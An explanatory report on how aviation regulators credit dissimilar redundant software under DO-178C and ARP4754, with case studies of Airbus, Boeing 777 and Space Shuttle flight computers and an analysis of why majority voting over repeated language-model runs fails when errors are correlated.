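Aviation regulators must decide how much credit to give a manufacturer for dissimilar software, although nobody can calculate how much it will help in a particular aircraft. Their main reference is DO-178C, which the American standards organization RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to show that airborne software meets their rules. DO-178C requires evidence about how a developer specified, wrote and checked the software, and dissimilarity can replace only a small part of that evidence. The standard has no formula for the combined reliability of several versions.

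### Levels A to E

Safety engineers list the ways each aircraft function could fail and classify each of these failure conditions by its worst effect. A catastrophic condition would usually destroy the aircraft and kill many of the people on board. A hazardous one could kill or seriously injure a few of them, or overload the crew so badly that they could no longer work reliably. A major condition might injure passengers or add significantly to the crew's workload, and a minor one might require only a routine change of flight plan. The software's design assurance level (DAL) then matches the worst condition the software could cause or contribute to.

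| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to change its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

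An objective is something the developer has to show, for example that the source code complies with the detailed design. The number of objectives falls most between levels C and D, because level D omits most of the checks on the detailed design and the code.

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but one takes a lot of work because it requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are turning and the aircraft is on the ground, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one with each of them false in turn. Decisions with many conditions need many more tests. The other objective concerns machine code that the compiler adds and that nobody can trace to the source code.

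Level A also requires more independence, which in DO-178C means someone other than the developer does the checking. At each of levels A to C, five of the objectives that require independence belong to quality assurance, as do both of those at level D. The software itself therefore needs independent verification only at level B, for 13 objectives, and at level A, for 25.

A level grades this evidence, and under DO-178C it does not imply any failure rate for the software. The two are easy to confuse because the rules for large aircraft set numerical targets for failure conditions. A catastrophic condition should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a hazardous one once in ten million and a major one once in 100,000. But safety analysts may not use a software level as they would use the failure rate of a pump or a processor. When they calculate that a catastrophic condition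 meets its target, the calculation covers hardware failures and includes no failure rate for the software.

### Why software gets no number

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli set out the reason in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), published a year before the previous edition, DO-178B. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. On average, it would run for about ten billion hours before failing. Testers would wait more than a million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Because a single failure is weak evidence, a test that could reliably tell this system from one ten times worse would take even longer, 342 years with 10,000 copies.

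Service records have the same limitation. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) reports that the software behind a 2020 Airbus A330 incident had already supported 8.7 million flights without showing the problem. Yet even a perfect record of that length supports a claim of only about one failure in three million flights.

Developers could instead track how a program improves as they correct it, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. One failed on 98% of inputs at first and on 0.08% after five rounds of correction. If the trend continued, its developers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach one failure in a billion hours, even if the program handled just one input a minute. Finding the last of these faults would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at 1,000 times normal speed. For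 the other five programs, finding the last fault would take 19 to 66 years at that speed.

If software versions failed independently, a few months of testing would be enough to support a claim about thousands of years of operation. Suppose that each of three versions fails on one input in a million and receives one input per second. Each version then fails about every 12 days, which testers can easily measure. If the failures are independent, a majority vote fails about three times in a trillion inputs, or once in roughly 10,000 years. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%, and the upper end is a million times the figure for independent versions.

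Measuring the dependence does not solve the problem. For versions A, B and C,

P(vote fails) = P(A and B fail) + P(A and C fail) + P(B and C fail) − 2P(all three fail)

The vote fails whenever any two versions fail together, so it fails at least as often as the pair most prone to failing together. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to show that each pair fails together less often than that, which takes as much testing as showing that a single program meets the same target.

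Engineers can also easily mistake a lack of observed coincident failures for evidence of independence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together and defeat the vote about three times in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no coincident failure. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

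An experiment like Knight and Leveson's can therefore refute independence for programs that fail often enough to observe, but no experiment can confirm it for programs reliable enough for the most critical aircraft functions. Butler and Finelli saw the same difficulty in models that allow for dependence, because someone still has to measure the dependence or guess it from much less reliable software. They concluded that the industry must either accept a lower reliability target or give up on demonstrating the current one by experiment, and they liked neither option.

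In effect, DO-178C does not rely on testing to show that software fails less than once in a billion hours. This is reasonable, but if testing cannot show that, it also cannot show that the level A process produces such software. The argument applies only to statistical evidence from running programs. It does not rule out other kinds, such as a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

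### What dissimilar versions earn

DO-178C calls N-version programming "multiple-version dissimilar software". Ashmore and colleagues, at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, summarize its position: any work that developers finish before the versions diverge, such as writing common requirements, can put the same error into all of them, and developers usually cannot measure how dissimilar the versions are or how much protection they give. Manufacturers therefore normally use dissimilarity in addition to meeting every requirement of the software's design assurance level. Airbus did this on the A320 and did not reduce the effort it spent on the quality of each program.

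DO-178C lets an applicant propose changes to the verification work because of dissimilarity. The applicant must show that the changed process still meets the verification objectives and detects errors equally well in every version. The versions must also work together in normal and abnormal conditions, including during state transitions. For any other change, the applicant must show equivalent coverage as justification and get the certification authority's agreement.

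The standard lists ways to make versions dissimilar, including different programming languages, compilers, processors and development teams. If separate teams with limited contact produced each version's requirements, design and code, the applicant can argue that verifying the versions counts as independent verification of the development. The analysis of test coverage must still be independent, as it would be for a single version.

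This is a much weaker claim than failure independence. Here a second team takes the place of a reviewer, who can also share a programmer's misconceptions. The condition about separate requirements is still demanding, because N-version teams would meet it only if each wrote its own detailed software requirements from the system's requirements.

Dissimilarity may also reduce the qualification that software tools need. A program that generates level A source code normally has to meet the strictest of five tool qualification levels, because its errors could end up in the aircraft. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, considered a developer who generates the code a second time with another tool and compares the results. In his analysis, the first generator needs no qualification, and the second generator and the comparison program need only the lowest level, provided the developer uses them only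 to check the source code. He would not accept the tools as dissimilar if they shared a library, and he had doubts about two tools written in the same language.

His paper gives a personal view, written after an industry forum failed to agree on the subject. Still, the example shows where credit for dissimilarity is easiest to justify, because the developer compares the actual code before flight and can investigate every difference, while a voter in an aircraft has only a fraction of a second. But the comparison misses any error that both generators make.

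Regulators in other fields are no closer to a formula. Ashmore and colleagues quote US nuclear guidance that versions written from the same requirements may not fail independently. They also quote a 2022 position paper from nuclear regulators in several countries, which describes current practice as engineering judgment with limited support from research. One flight-related criterion in a US military handbook does set a figure, requiring the probability of a common-mode failure to be about one in a billion unless the buyer specifies otherwise. Fault trees and hazard analysis are accepted as verification. Butler and Finelli's argument means that no feasible amount of testing could support such a figure for software that several channels share.

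Ashmore and colleagues instead propose a qualitative assessment that compares eight kinds of protection with the kinds of failure they might prevent. They expect design diversity to help considerably when one channel gives an undetected wrong answer, but only moderately when all channels do, and in that case they rate extensive testing more highly. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, but those for design diversity fit the experiments with human programmers, where voting removed most isolated failures and left the shared ones.

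### Lower levels for independent items

A manufacturer can get more credit earlier, when engineers divide a function among the parts of a system and assign each part a design assurance level. ARP4754B, SAE International's 2023 guide to aircraft and system development, covers this step. The credit applies when a failure condition can occur only if two or more independent functions or items go wrong. An item is a piece of hardware or software with its own development process.

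Pothon summarizes the allocation table from the previous edition, ARP4754A. If a single item could cause a catastrophic condition, it needs level A. If errors in two independent items would have to combine, the manufacturer has two options:

- Develop one item to level A and the other to at least level C.
- Develop both items to level B.

For a hazardous condition, each of these levels is one step lower. In every case, an item must also meet the level required for its own worst individual effect.

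In a hypothetical aircraft, one computer moves the elevator, the control surface that pitches the nose up or down, and a second computer monitors the first and disconnects it if something looks wrong. A sudden full deflection would be catastrophic, but it can happen only if the first computer gives a wrong command and the monitor fails to stop it. If the two programs are independent, they could be assigned design assurance levels A and C, or both level B.

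The engineers then look at what each program could do alone. Suppose a faulty monitor could disconnect a healthy computer, and losing that computer would be hazardous. The monitor then needs at least level B, which rules out the combination of levels A and C. The remaining options are one program at level A and the other at level B, or both at level B. Most manufacturers would presumably choose level B for both.

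This allocation does not save much work, because two level B programs must meet 69 objectives each, compared with 71 for a single level A program. The manufacturer gains protection against a design fault in one program without running the level A tests on either.

The allocation also gives far less credit than failure independence would justify. If level C software really failed once in 100,000 hours, two independent programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours, which is ten times better than the target for a catastrophic condition. Two level C programs would then be enough, but ARP4754A did not allow that combination. That restriction seems right given the experimental results, but nobody has measured whether two level B programs are as safe as one at level A. The Eckhardt and Lee model suggests that there is no single answer, because the benefit of a second program depends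 on how much difficulty varies across the inputs.

### Three kinds of independence

Engineers who work with these documents use the word "independence" in three ways:

- Independence of verifiers, in DO-178C, means that the person checking a piece of work did not produce it.
- Independence of requirements, which ARP4754B calls functional independence, means that two functions have different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement is unlikely to affect both. Wheel brakes and reverse thrust both slow an aircraft on the runway, for example, but they do it in different ways.
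- Independence of items means that the developers of two items worked differently enough to make a common development error unlikely.

Independent verification and independence between items are both different from failure independence. A level A program has independent verifiers even if it is the only program in the system. Two programs written by separate teams can be independent items and still fail on the same inputs.

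In N-version programming, versions written from one specification can be independent items, but they share the same requirements. In the elevator example, if both computers ran versions of the same control program, the two versions could have level B, but the function they share would still need level A treatment. Its requirements would have to go through the most rigorous checks, because a mistake in them could cause both versions to fail.

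### Common-mode analysis

A manufacturer that claims two items are independent must support the claim with a common-mode analysis, using methods described in SAE's guide ARP4761. Engineers usually begin with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a failure condition. Wherever the tree shows that two things must fail together, they look for a single cause that could make both fail.

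For the two elevator computers, they would ask whether the programs share requirements, a library or a compiler, and whether the computers use the same type of processor. They would also check for shared sensors, power supplies and cooling, and ask whether one manufacturing flaw or maintenance mistake could affect both computers. If they find a shared element, the manufacturer can remove it or justify keeping it, for instance by developing a shared library to level A.

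According to Ashmore and colleagues, the 1996 edition of ARP4761 offers several techniques for finding parts prone to common-mode failure, but does not describe how to protect software against it. The techniques also find only shared causes that an engineer can name. In the Knight–Leveson and NASA experiments, unrelated mistakes in different programs sometimes made them fail on the same inputs. A checklist of shared parts would not have revealed those cases. An analyst would have had to ask which inputs were difficult for more than one program.

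### Where trained models do not fit

DO-178C assumes that people write requirements, turn them into a design and then into code, and can trace each step to the one before. A neural network gets its behavior from training, which adjusts a large set of numbers called weights until the outputs match the examples well enough. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for three aerospace companies, describes how this affects the usual objectives.

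Tracing code to requirements is the clearest problem. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and a developer can trace these operations to a design in the ordinary way. But the same program could run a good network or a dangerous one, depending on the weights, and nobody can identify the weight that implements a particular requirement. EASA (2026), in a paper for a meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also notes that developers may be unable to fully describe how such systems behave by breaking requirements down step by step.

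A neural network satisfies coverage measures too easily. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can reach 100% coverage. Coverage therefore doesn't help find gaps in the tests or requirements for a network, whereas untested code in a conventional program is a sign that either may be incomplete.

Regulators and industry want to fill the gap with "learning assurance." A developer shows that the training data were correct and representative, tests the model on separate data, and provides evidence that the model will perform well on inputs it has not seen. EASA wants a measurable bound on that performance. Developers must also check that the model behaves the same after they transfer it from the training computers to the aircraft.

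Much of what applies to ordinary software, including the limits of identical copies, also applies to a neural network with fixed weights. The FAA plans to start with these static models.

### The rules for machine learning in late 2026

EASA, the FAA and the industry committees have so far kept trained models away from the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept machine-learned components only if they contain no item at level A or B, and only if developers train them in advance on labeled examples. The agency also does not allow developers to reduce a component's level just because it is part of a larger system.

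The FAA has worked case by case. Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to suggest a cruising altitude to pilots, a level D function, and agreed with the FAA on the evidence it would provide. The normal requirements still applied in full to the network, even though it was only part of the software.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, describes a draft that goes no higher than level C and covers only models that do not change after training. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels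 A and B.

EASA's own rules are unfinished too. The agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and the comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September the industry was still waiting for the agency's responses and a second proposal. EASA (2026) also released a new draft of its technical guidance, which now covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Comments were due by 12 August.

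An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes one possible source of credit in that draft. If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required level by one step, though not for the most catastrophic failure conditions. This credit would be for the system's benefits, not for redundancy.

The current policies allow little use of redundancy with neural networks. Two different networks, each at level B, cannot share a function whose failure would be catastrophic, because EASA excludes level B and the draft standard does not cover it. A level C network paired with a conventional level A program would stay within the draft standard's limit, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the safety assessment of whole systems to stay largely the same. But EASA's refusal to reduce levels seems to exclude this combination too, if the network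 would have needed a higher level without the conventional program.

If regulators later relax these limits, common-mode analysis will have to cover training as well as compilers and power supplies. Two companies could use separate teams and different network designs but train on the same public collection of runway images. If that collection contained few pictures of snow, both networks might miss the same snow-covered runway.

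## Dissimilar channels in flight-control computers

DO-178C largely lets manufacturers decide how different their redundant programs should be. The designers of the Airbus A320, the Boeing 777 and the Space Shuttle made three quite different choices. All three vehicles are *fly-by-wire*, meaning that the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far each control surface should move and send a command to its actuator.

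A flight-control computer can endanger an aircraft by sending a wrong command that drives a control surface to full deflection, which engineers call a runaway. The aircraft is also in danger if all the computers stop, because nothing is left to move the surfaces. Shutting a computer down at the first sign of trouble makes a runaway less likely but the loss of all the computers more likely, so a design must protect against both.

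### Two kinds of computer on Airbus aircraft

On the Airbus A310, losing the computers that moved the slats and flaps only added to the crew's workload. The A320, which entered service in 1988, uses electrical signals for all its control surfaces, so its computers must keep working in all circumstances. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, by Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), three engineers at the French manufacturer Aerospatiale, describes how the system keeps working.

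The aircraft has five flight-control computers, any one of which can keep it flying safely. Each contains a command unit and a monitor unit, with separate processors, memories, power supplies and programs. The command unit moves the control surfaces, and the monitor unit separately calculates where they should be. If the two results differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and the next one in order of priority takes over. The two units in each computer can therefore detect a failure, and the five computers together can mask it without a majority vote.

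Two of the five flight-control computers are elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which Thomson-CSF built around the 68010 microprocessor. The other three are spoiler and elevator computers (SECs), which SFENA and Aerospatiale built around the 80186. The two types have different functional specifications. Within each type, the command and monitor units also run different software, so the system contains four programs. Briere and colleagues note that one program could provide the functions. Using different command and monitor software protects against a runaway, because both programs would have to produce similar wrong results to cause one. Using two types of computer protects against a fault that stops every computer.

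The two types of computer also have somewhat different jobs. One contains the "normal" control laws, which use measurements of the aircraft's motion to keep it from stalling or flying too fast. The other contains only simpler "direct" laws, which move each control surface in proportion to the pilot's stick. Because the second type has no stall protection, it cannot inherit an error in the specification of that function. N-version programming lacks this safeguard because all its versions have to perform the same function. The drawback is that pilots lose the protection when something else has already gone wrong and the aircraft falls back on the direct laws.

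Bishop describes this kind of diversity as common in engineering. For instance, a nuclear plant may be able to stop its reaction with either shutdown rods or water containing boron.

The later A330 and A340 have three primary and two secondary computers, arranged in much the same way. On the A340, a tool generated part of the primary computers' software from a graphic specification, while programmers wrote the secondary computers' software by hand. The tool had two code translators, one for the command unit and one for the monitor. Both translators used the same specification language, so a flaw in the definition of a symbol could reach both programs. The engineers' simulators also shared parts with this tool. Briere and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes the simulations more realistic, but an error in the shared parts could affect both the simulation and the aircraft.

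Keeping the hardware different became harder as electronics suppliers disappeared. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris report in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that two teams choosing their components independently became more likely to choose some of the same ones. Airbus therefore had the teams agree on different components, a change it called a move from "random" to "managed" dissimilarity. This is an example of Salako and Strigini's point that coordinating two teams can make their products more different than isolating them would.

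The A320 and A380 have a last backup for when all the flight-control computers stop working. Traverse (2003) describes it as a way to keep the aircraft flying while the crew restarts the computers or the electrical supply. The backup is a mechanical link to the rudder and horizontal stabilizer on the A320, and it is electrical on the A380. Airbus does not count it when showing that the aircraft meets certification requirements.

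### One program and three processors on the Boeing 777

The 777 entered service in June 1995 with three primary flight computers, which Boeing calls channels. Each channel contains three computing units, or lanes. FlightGlobal reports that the lanes use three different sets of microprocessors but do identical calculations.

According to *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), the system compares results at two stages. Within each computer, two lanes can declare the third faulty. Each computer then compares its command with those of the other two and sends the middle value to the electronics that control the actuators. Every computer contains all three types of processor, so a design fault in one type should disable only one lane in each computer and leave the other two working. A fault in the program would affect all nine lanes.

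Boeing originally planned to use more than one program. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reports that three separate teams at the supplier, GEC-Avionics, began writing the code. Pilgrim, an engineer at BAE Systems, which later absorbed GEC-Avionics, recalls that the three programs were to be written in C, Ada and PLM. Boeing then chose to have one team write a single program for all the computers. Palin, another engineer from the supplier, says that this program is written in Ada and that three different compilers translate it for the three processors.

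The newspaper's explanation comes from an unnamed source close to GEC-Avionics, who complained that the teams kept asking Boeing to clarify the specification and that this slowed the work. The source did not say that the answers had made the teams less independent. Boeing published a different argument, that isolating the teams would obstruct useful communication.

Both explanations point to the trouble that questions about the specification caused in N-version experiments. Boeing's answers were plausibly making the teams less independent, but the delay is the better-documented reason. Even with a single program, the final version arrived in April 1995, 11 months late and about four weeks before the first aircraft was delivered.

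Different compilers protect against errors in translating the program, but not against mistakes in the program or its requirements. Such a mistake affected the 777's early test flights. The flight computers compared the rudder's measured position with the commanded position and shut down rudder control if the difference was too large. The Seattle Times reports that the programmers had underestimated how much the tail would flex. As a result, the rudder appeared to have moved about two degrees too far, and the computers shut down rudder control on several flights. Engineers fixed this by allowing a larger difference. Three separately written programs would have helped only if the teams had chosen different limits.

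The 777 also has a simpler backup. Four identical units of mostly analog electronics normally carry out the flight computers' commands, but in "direct" mode they bypass the computers and respond to the pilot's controls. Cables also connect the cockpit to two spoilers and the stabilizer. This backup does not depend on the flight program, so it makes up for some of the diversity that Boeing gave up. However, if the same mistake makes all nine lanes produce the same wrong command, comparing the lanes will not reveal the error, and the pilots may have to recognize the problem and switch the computers off.

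### The Space Shuttle's backup computer

The Shuttle could not have a direct mode of this kind. *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, from a NASA account of the vehicle's electronics, explains that the Shuttle was aerodynamically unstable, so nobody could fly it by hand during ascent and entry, even briefly, without a computer constantly stabilizing it.

NASA's Space Shuttle used five computers. According to Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, four ran identical software and the fifth ran different software in case a fault affected all four. IBM won the contract for the main program in 1974. In the interview *Shuttle Primary Computer System*, an IBM manager recalls that the operating system was probably the hardest part, because the company had never tried to make a set of redundant computers run in step. *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers*, a 1976 IBM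 paper by Sklaroff, gives one of the requirements, which was that the set had to detect every failure that affected a flight-critical function when more than two computers were running.

Rockwell, which built the orbiter, supplied the fifth computer's program. It was smaller than IBM's and ran on the same type of computer. It took no part in voting, and the crew had to switch to it by hand.

A timing fault involving this backup delayed the Shuttle's first launch by two days. On 10 April 1981, shortly before the planned lift-off, the backup computer could not synchronize with the other four, so NASA stopped the countdown. Part of the software on the first of the four had started one cycle out of step with the rest, and the other three computers had copied its timing. This could happen in about one start-up in 67.

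The four main computers agreed with one another throughout, so comparing them could not have revealed the fault. It was exposed only because the backup failed to connect with them. Dissimilar channels have to exchange data and stay synchronized, and the connections between them can contain design faults that a single program would not have.

### Which parts stayed the same

The table compares the ELACs and SECs of the A320, the nine lanes of the 777, and the main and backup computers of the Shuttle.

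| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 | Space Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Different | Shared | Different |
| Specification | Different | Shared | Partly shared |
| Processor and compiler | Different | Three of each | Shared type of computer |
| Source code | Four programs | One program, shared by all lanes | Two programs, one of them shared by four computers |
| Function | SECs simpler | Shared by all lanes, with a simpler analog fallback | Backup simpler |
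| Sensors | Shared | Shared | Shared |

None of the three designs closely follows the original plan for N-version programming. Airbus and NASA made the backup simpler than the main system, and Boeing relied on analog electronics that do not run the flight program. This is probably a better use of a second design than another full version, because a simpler program has fewer places for mistakes and avoids some of the difficult cases.

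Different computers can still act on the same wrong data. On 1 August 2005, a 777 flying from Australia to Malaysia on autopilot suffered what Johnson and Holloway call a significant upset. Because of a software anomaly, the unit that measures the aircraft's speed and motion had used readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and it passed the results to the flight computers and the autopilot. Using three types of processor did not help, because all of them would have done the same calculation on the same wrong numbers.

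A similar unit on an Airbus A330 produced random spikes in its data in October 2008. The aircraft pitched nose-down twice and at one point lost 650 feet, according to the Australian investigators' early account, which Cousot (2009) reproduces. Their final report in 2011 also found that the primary computers' filtering method could not handle spikes that arrived at a particular interval. The A330 had three such units, and Airbus's normal laws were supposed to rely on at least two sources that agreed, so the protection from redundant sensors depended on the program that compared their readings.

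### The evidence from service

By 2006, Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours, and Traverse and colleagues called the experience satisfactory. But a system that exactly met the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would have had a 4% chance of such a failure in that time, and a system that failed ten times as often would still have had about a 67% chance of none. The 40 million hours also came from several aircraft models with different software, and a program that works well on one vehicle can fail on another, as Ariane 5 showed.

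A good record also would not separate the effect of dissimilarity from the effect of developing each program to level A. If the programs rarely fail, the second type is rarely needed, and the record would look much the same without it.

Occasions when every computer of one type failed are more informative, and Traverse and colleagues describe two. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and both ELACs overheated, because a batch of them contained a component that could not tolerate the full specified temperature range. On an A340 flight, an unusual failure of a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. In both cases the other type kept working, and Airbus concluded that having two types was fully justified. That seems right, although both failures began in the hardware and provide little evidence about differences between programs.

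The 2020 A330 incident that Ashmore and colleagues cite did involve software. As the aircraft landed in Taipei, all three primary computers disconnected themselves within moments of each other. In each one, the command and monitor units were slightly out of step, and when the pilot moved the rudder pedals, the two units' rudder commands differed by more than the threshold. The comparison was meant to prevent a runaway, but it shut down computers that were not broken. It shut down all three because they ran identical software. The secondary computers kept control, but the aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic braking, and stopped about ten meters from the end of the runway.

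The second type of computer therefore worked on all three occasions, but three is a very small sample. Even if the second type had a 63% chance of failing whenever the first type failed, it would still work three times in a row about one time in 20. The three cases are good evidence that a second type can help, but they cannot show that the two types fail independently.

Other cases may have occurred without becoming public. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the scarcity of public data on proprietary high-integrity systems as a research gap. A failure that a backup handles is much less likely to be published than an accident. Manufacturers' records of how often one type of computer failed, and what the other was doing at the time, would be far more useful than another total of flight hours.

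## Voting over repeated runs of one model

Airbus and NASA paid separate teams to write a second flight program, but anyone using a language model can get a second answer by running the model again. Researchers call drawing many answers to one question *repeated sampling*, and they call returning the most common final answer *self-consistency*. Each run uses new random draws, but this does not make the runs independent channels. If they did fail independently, a majority vote among a few of them would be far more reliable than a single run, and every extra run would reduce the error rate further.

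### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel, Surendira and colleagues make this argument most explicitly in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). Their paper, from the AI company Lyzr, describes a system that splits a business task into small actions, such as extracting the line items from an invoice. It runs each action five times and takes the majority answer. When the vote is close, it adds more runs, up to 13. The name comes from Six Sigma, a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million.

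If each run fails with probability 0.05 and the runs fail independently, at least three out of five fail with probability

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012

Patel and colleagues report that the error rate fell from 5% to 0.11%. They report 3.4 errors per million actions with up to 13 runs.

The paper assumes that runs with different random seeds (the starting values for the random draws) fail independently. Its evaluation used models from three companies, but the assumption requires only different seeds. Patel and colleagues do give correlations between errors of 0.42 for one model, 0.18 after varying the temperature, and about 0.08 for different model families, but they don't explain how they measured these correlations.

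The evaluation covers invoices, customer support tickets and contracts, but the paper does not give the number of actions tested. An appendix derives the error rates directly from the formula above, so they look like predictions rather than measurements. A test would need about 900,000 actions without an error to show with 95% confidence that a system makes no more than 3.4 errors per million actions.

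The paper's other calculations also contradict its results. It gives a formula for the error rate of a vote when errors are correlated, (1 − ρ)P + ρp, where ρ is the correlation, p is the error rate of one run and P is the error rate of the vote if runs are independent. With the lowest reported correlation, 0.08, this gives about 0.5% for five votes, more than four times the reported 0.11%. Patel and colleagues also calculate that 11 votes would meet the 3.4-per-million target even with a correlation of 0.99, but they seem to have rearranged the formula wrongly. Eleven votes miss the target even with no correlation, and 13 meet it only if the correlation is no more than about 0.00005.

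Close votes also suggest that the errors were not independent. They occurred on about 11% of actions, but independent errors at a rate of 5% would produce them on at most about 2%. Either the errors were concentrated on difficult actions, or the system sometimes counted equivalent answers as different. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error shared by all the runs, but they assume that such errors are rare.

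### Independent only for a fixed input

Runs of one model can be nearly independent when the input is fixed. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzed a small model's answers to 500 mathematics problems, with 256 runs per problem in each of five sessions. The model's chance of solving a given problem barely changed between sessions, and these changes produced a correlation between runs of only about 0.0007. But across all the problems, the correlation between two runs on the same problem was 0.40, because some problems were much harder than others.

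This is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for separately written programs, with θ(x) now standing for the chance that one run fails on input x. Suppose a model fails with probability 0.01 on 95% of inputs and with probability 0.9 on the other 5%. A single run then fails with probability

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0545

Putting 0.0545 into the formula for three independent channels, 3p² − 2p³, predicts that a vote will fail on 0.86% of inputs. The correct method is to apply the formula to the easy and difficult inputs separately and then average the results:

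0.95 × 0.000298 + 0.05 × 0.972 ≈ 0.0489

The true error rate is therefore 4.89%, nearly six times the prediction.

| Votes | Error if runs were independent over all inputs | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.45% | 5.45% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 4.89% |
| 5 | 0.15% | 4.96% |
| 9 | 0.005% | 5.00% |

Easy inputs account for only 0.95 percentage points of the original 5.45% error rate, and three votes remove nearly all of that. On the difficult inputs, voting makes a wrong answer more likely, so nine votes do slightly worse than three. Patel and colleagues present their formula for correlated errors as an upper bound, but here it gives 4.2%, which is below the true error rate for three votes.

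As the number of runs grows, the error rate approaches the share of inputs on which the majority answer is wrong, just as it does with separately written versions. That share is 5% in this example. The error rate can also change direction as runs are added, and *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) covers cases in which it does so repeatedly.

Running each input twice would be enough to expose the problem. In the example, both runs fail on 4.06% of inputs, compared with 0.30% if they were independent. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives limits on the accuracy of voting with unlimited runs from only two figures: the average accuracy of one run and the chance that two runs are both right. In the example, the error rate with unlimited votes must lie between 2.7% and 8.2%. This range is wide, but it rules out the exponential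 improvement.

### More than two possible answers

Many questions have more than two possible answers, so the right one can win without a majority under *plurality voting*, which returns the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. With enough runs, the right answer will win. If the model is still right 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, that wrong answer will win instead. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from it alone whether voting will help.

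The number of votes needed depends on the gap between the most common answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that K votes return the most common answer with probability at least

1 − (A − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2)

where A is the number of possible answers and γ is the gap. In the example with seven scattered wrong answers, γ is 0.2, and 328 votes are enough to guarantee a 99% chance of returning the right one. The guarantee is cautious, and fewer votes would usually do. But halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. The exponential term describes how quickly the vote settles on the model's favorite answer, which may be wrong.

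In Bay and Yearick's data, the model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45%, because the errors were scattered across different wrong answers. On the other 55%, with enough runs, a wrong answer would win the vote almost every time, even where the model sometimes found the right one.

Models often favor one particular wrong answer on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) published 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. One of the two tests was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used these answers to check the kind of calculation in the Six Sigma paper. The check assumed that every question had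 the same average error rate and that wrong answers were spread evenly over the other options. If so, 50 votes would settle on a wrong answer at most 0.6% of the time for three of the four combinations of model and prompt, and 8.8% for the fourth. The actual votes were wrong 42% to 60% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then gave each question its own error rate and favored wrong answers, but kept the runs independent. This reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among runs when the vote was wrong. In a separate test of five open-weight models, the same method reproduced nearly all of the agreement. On competition mathematics, it reproduced only 59% to 78% for the GPT-4.1 models. The students had written their own prompts, which may explain much of the remaining agreement.

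Letting a model reason before it answers makes it more accurate, but the errors that remain are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models, each with its reasoning mode on and off and its weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one mathematics test, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions that fewer than half the runs answered correctly, from 37% to 14% on average. This improved single runs but did not make voting much better at correcting errors.

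### What voting gained in experiments

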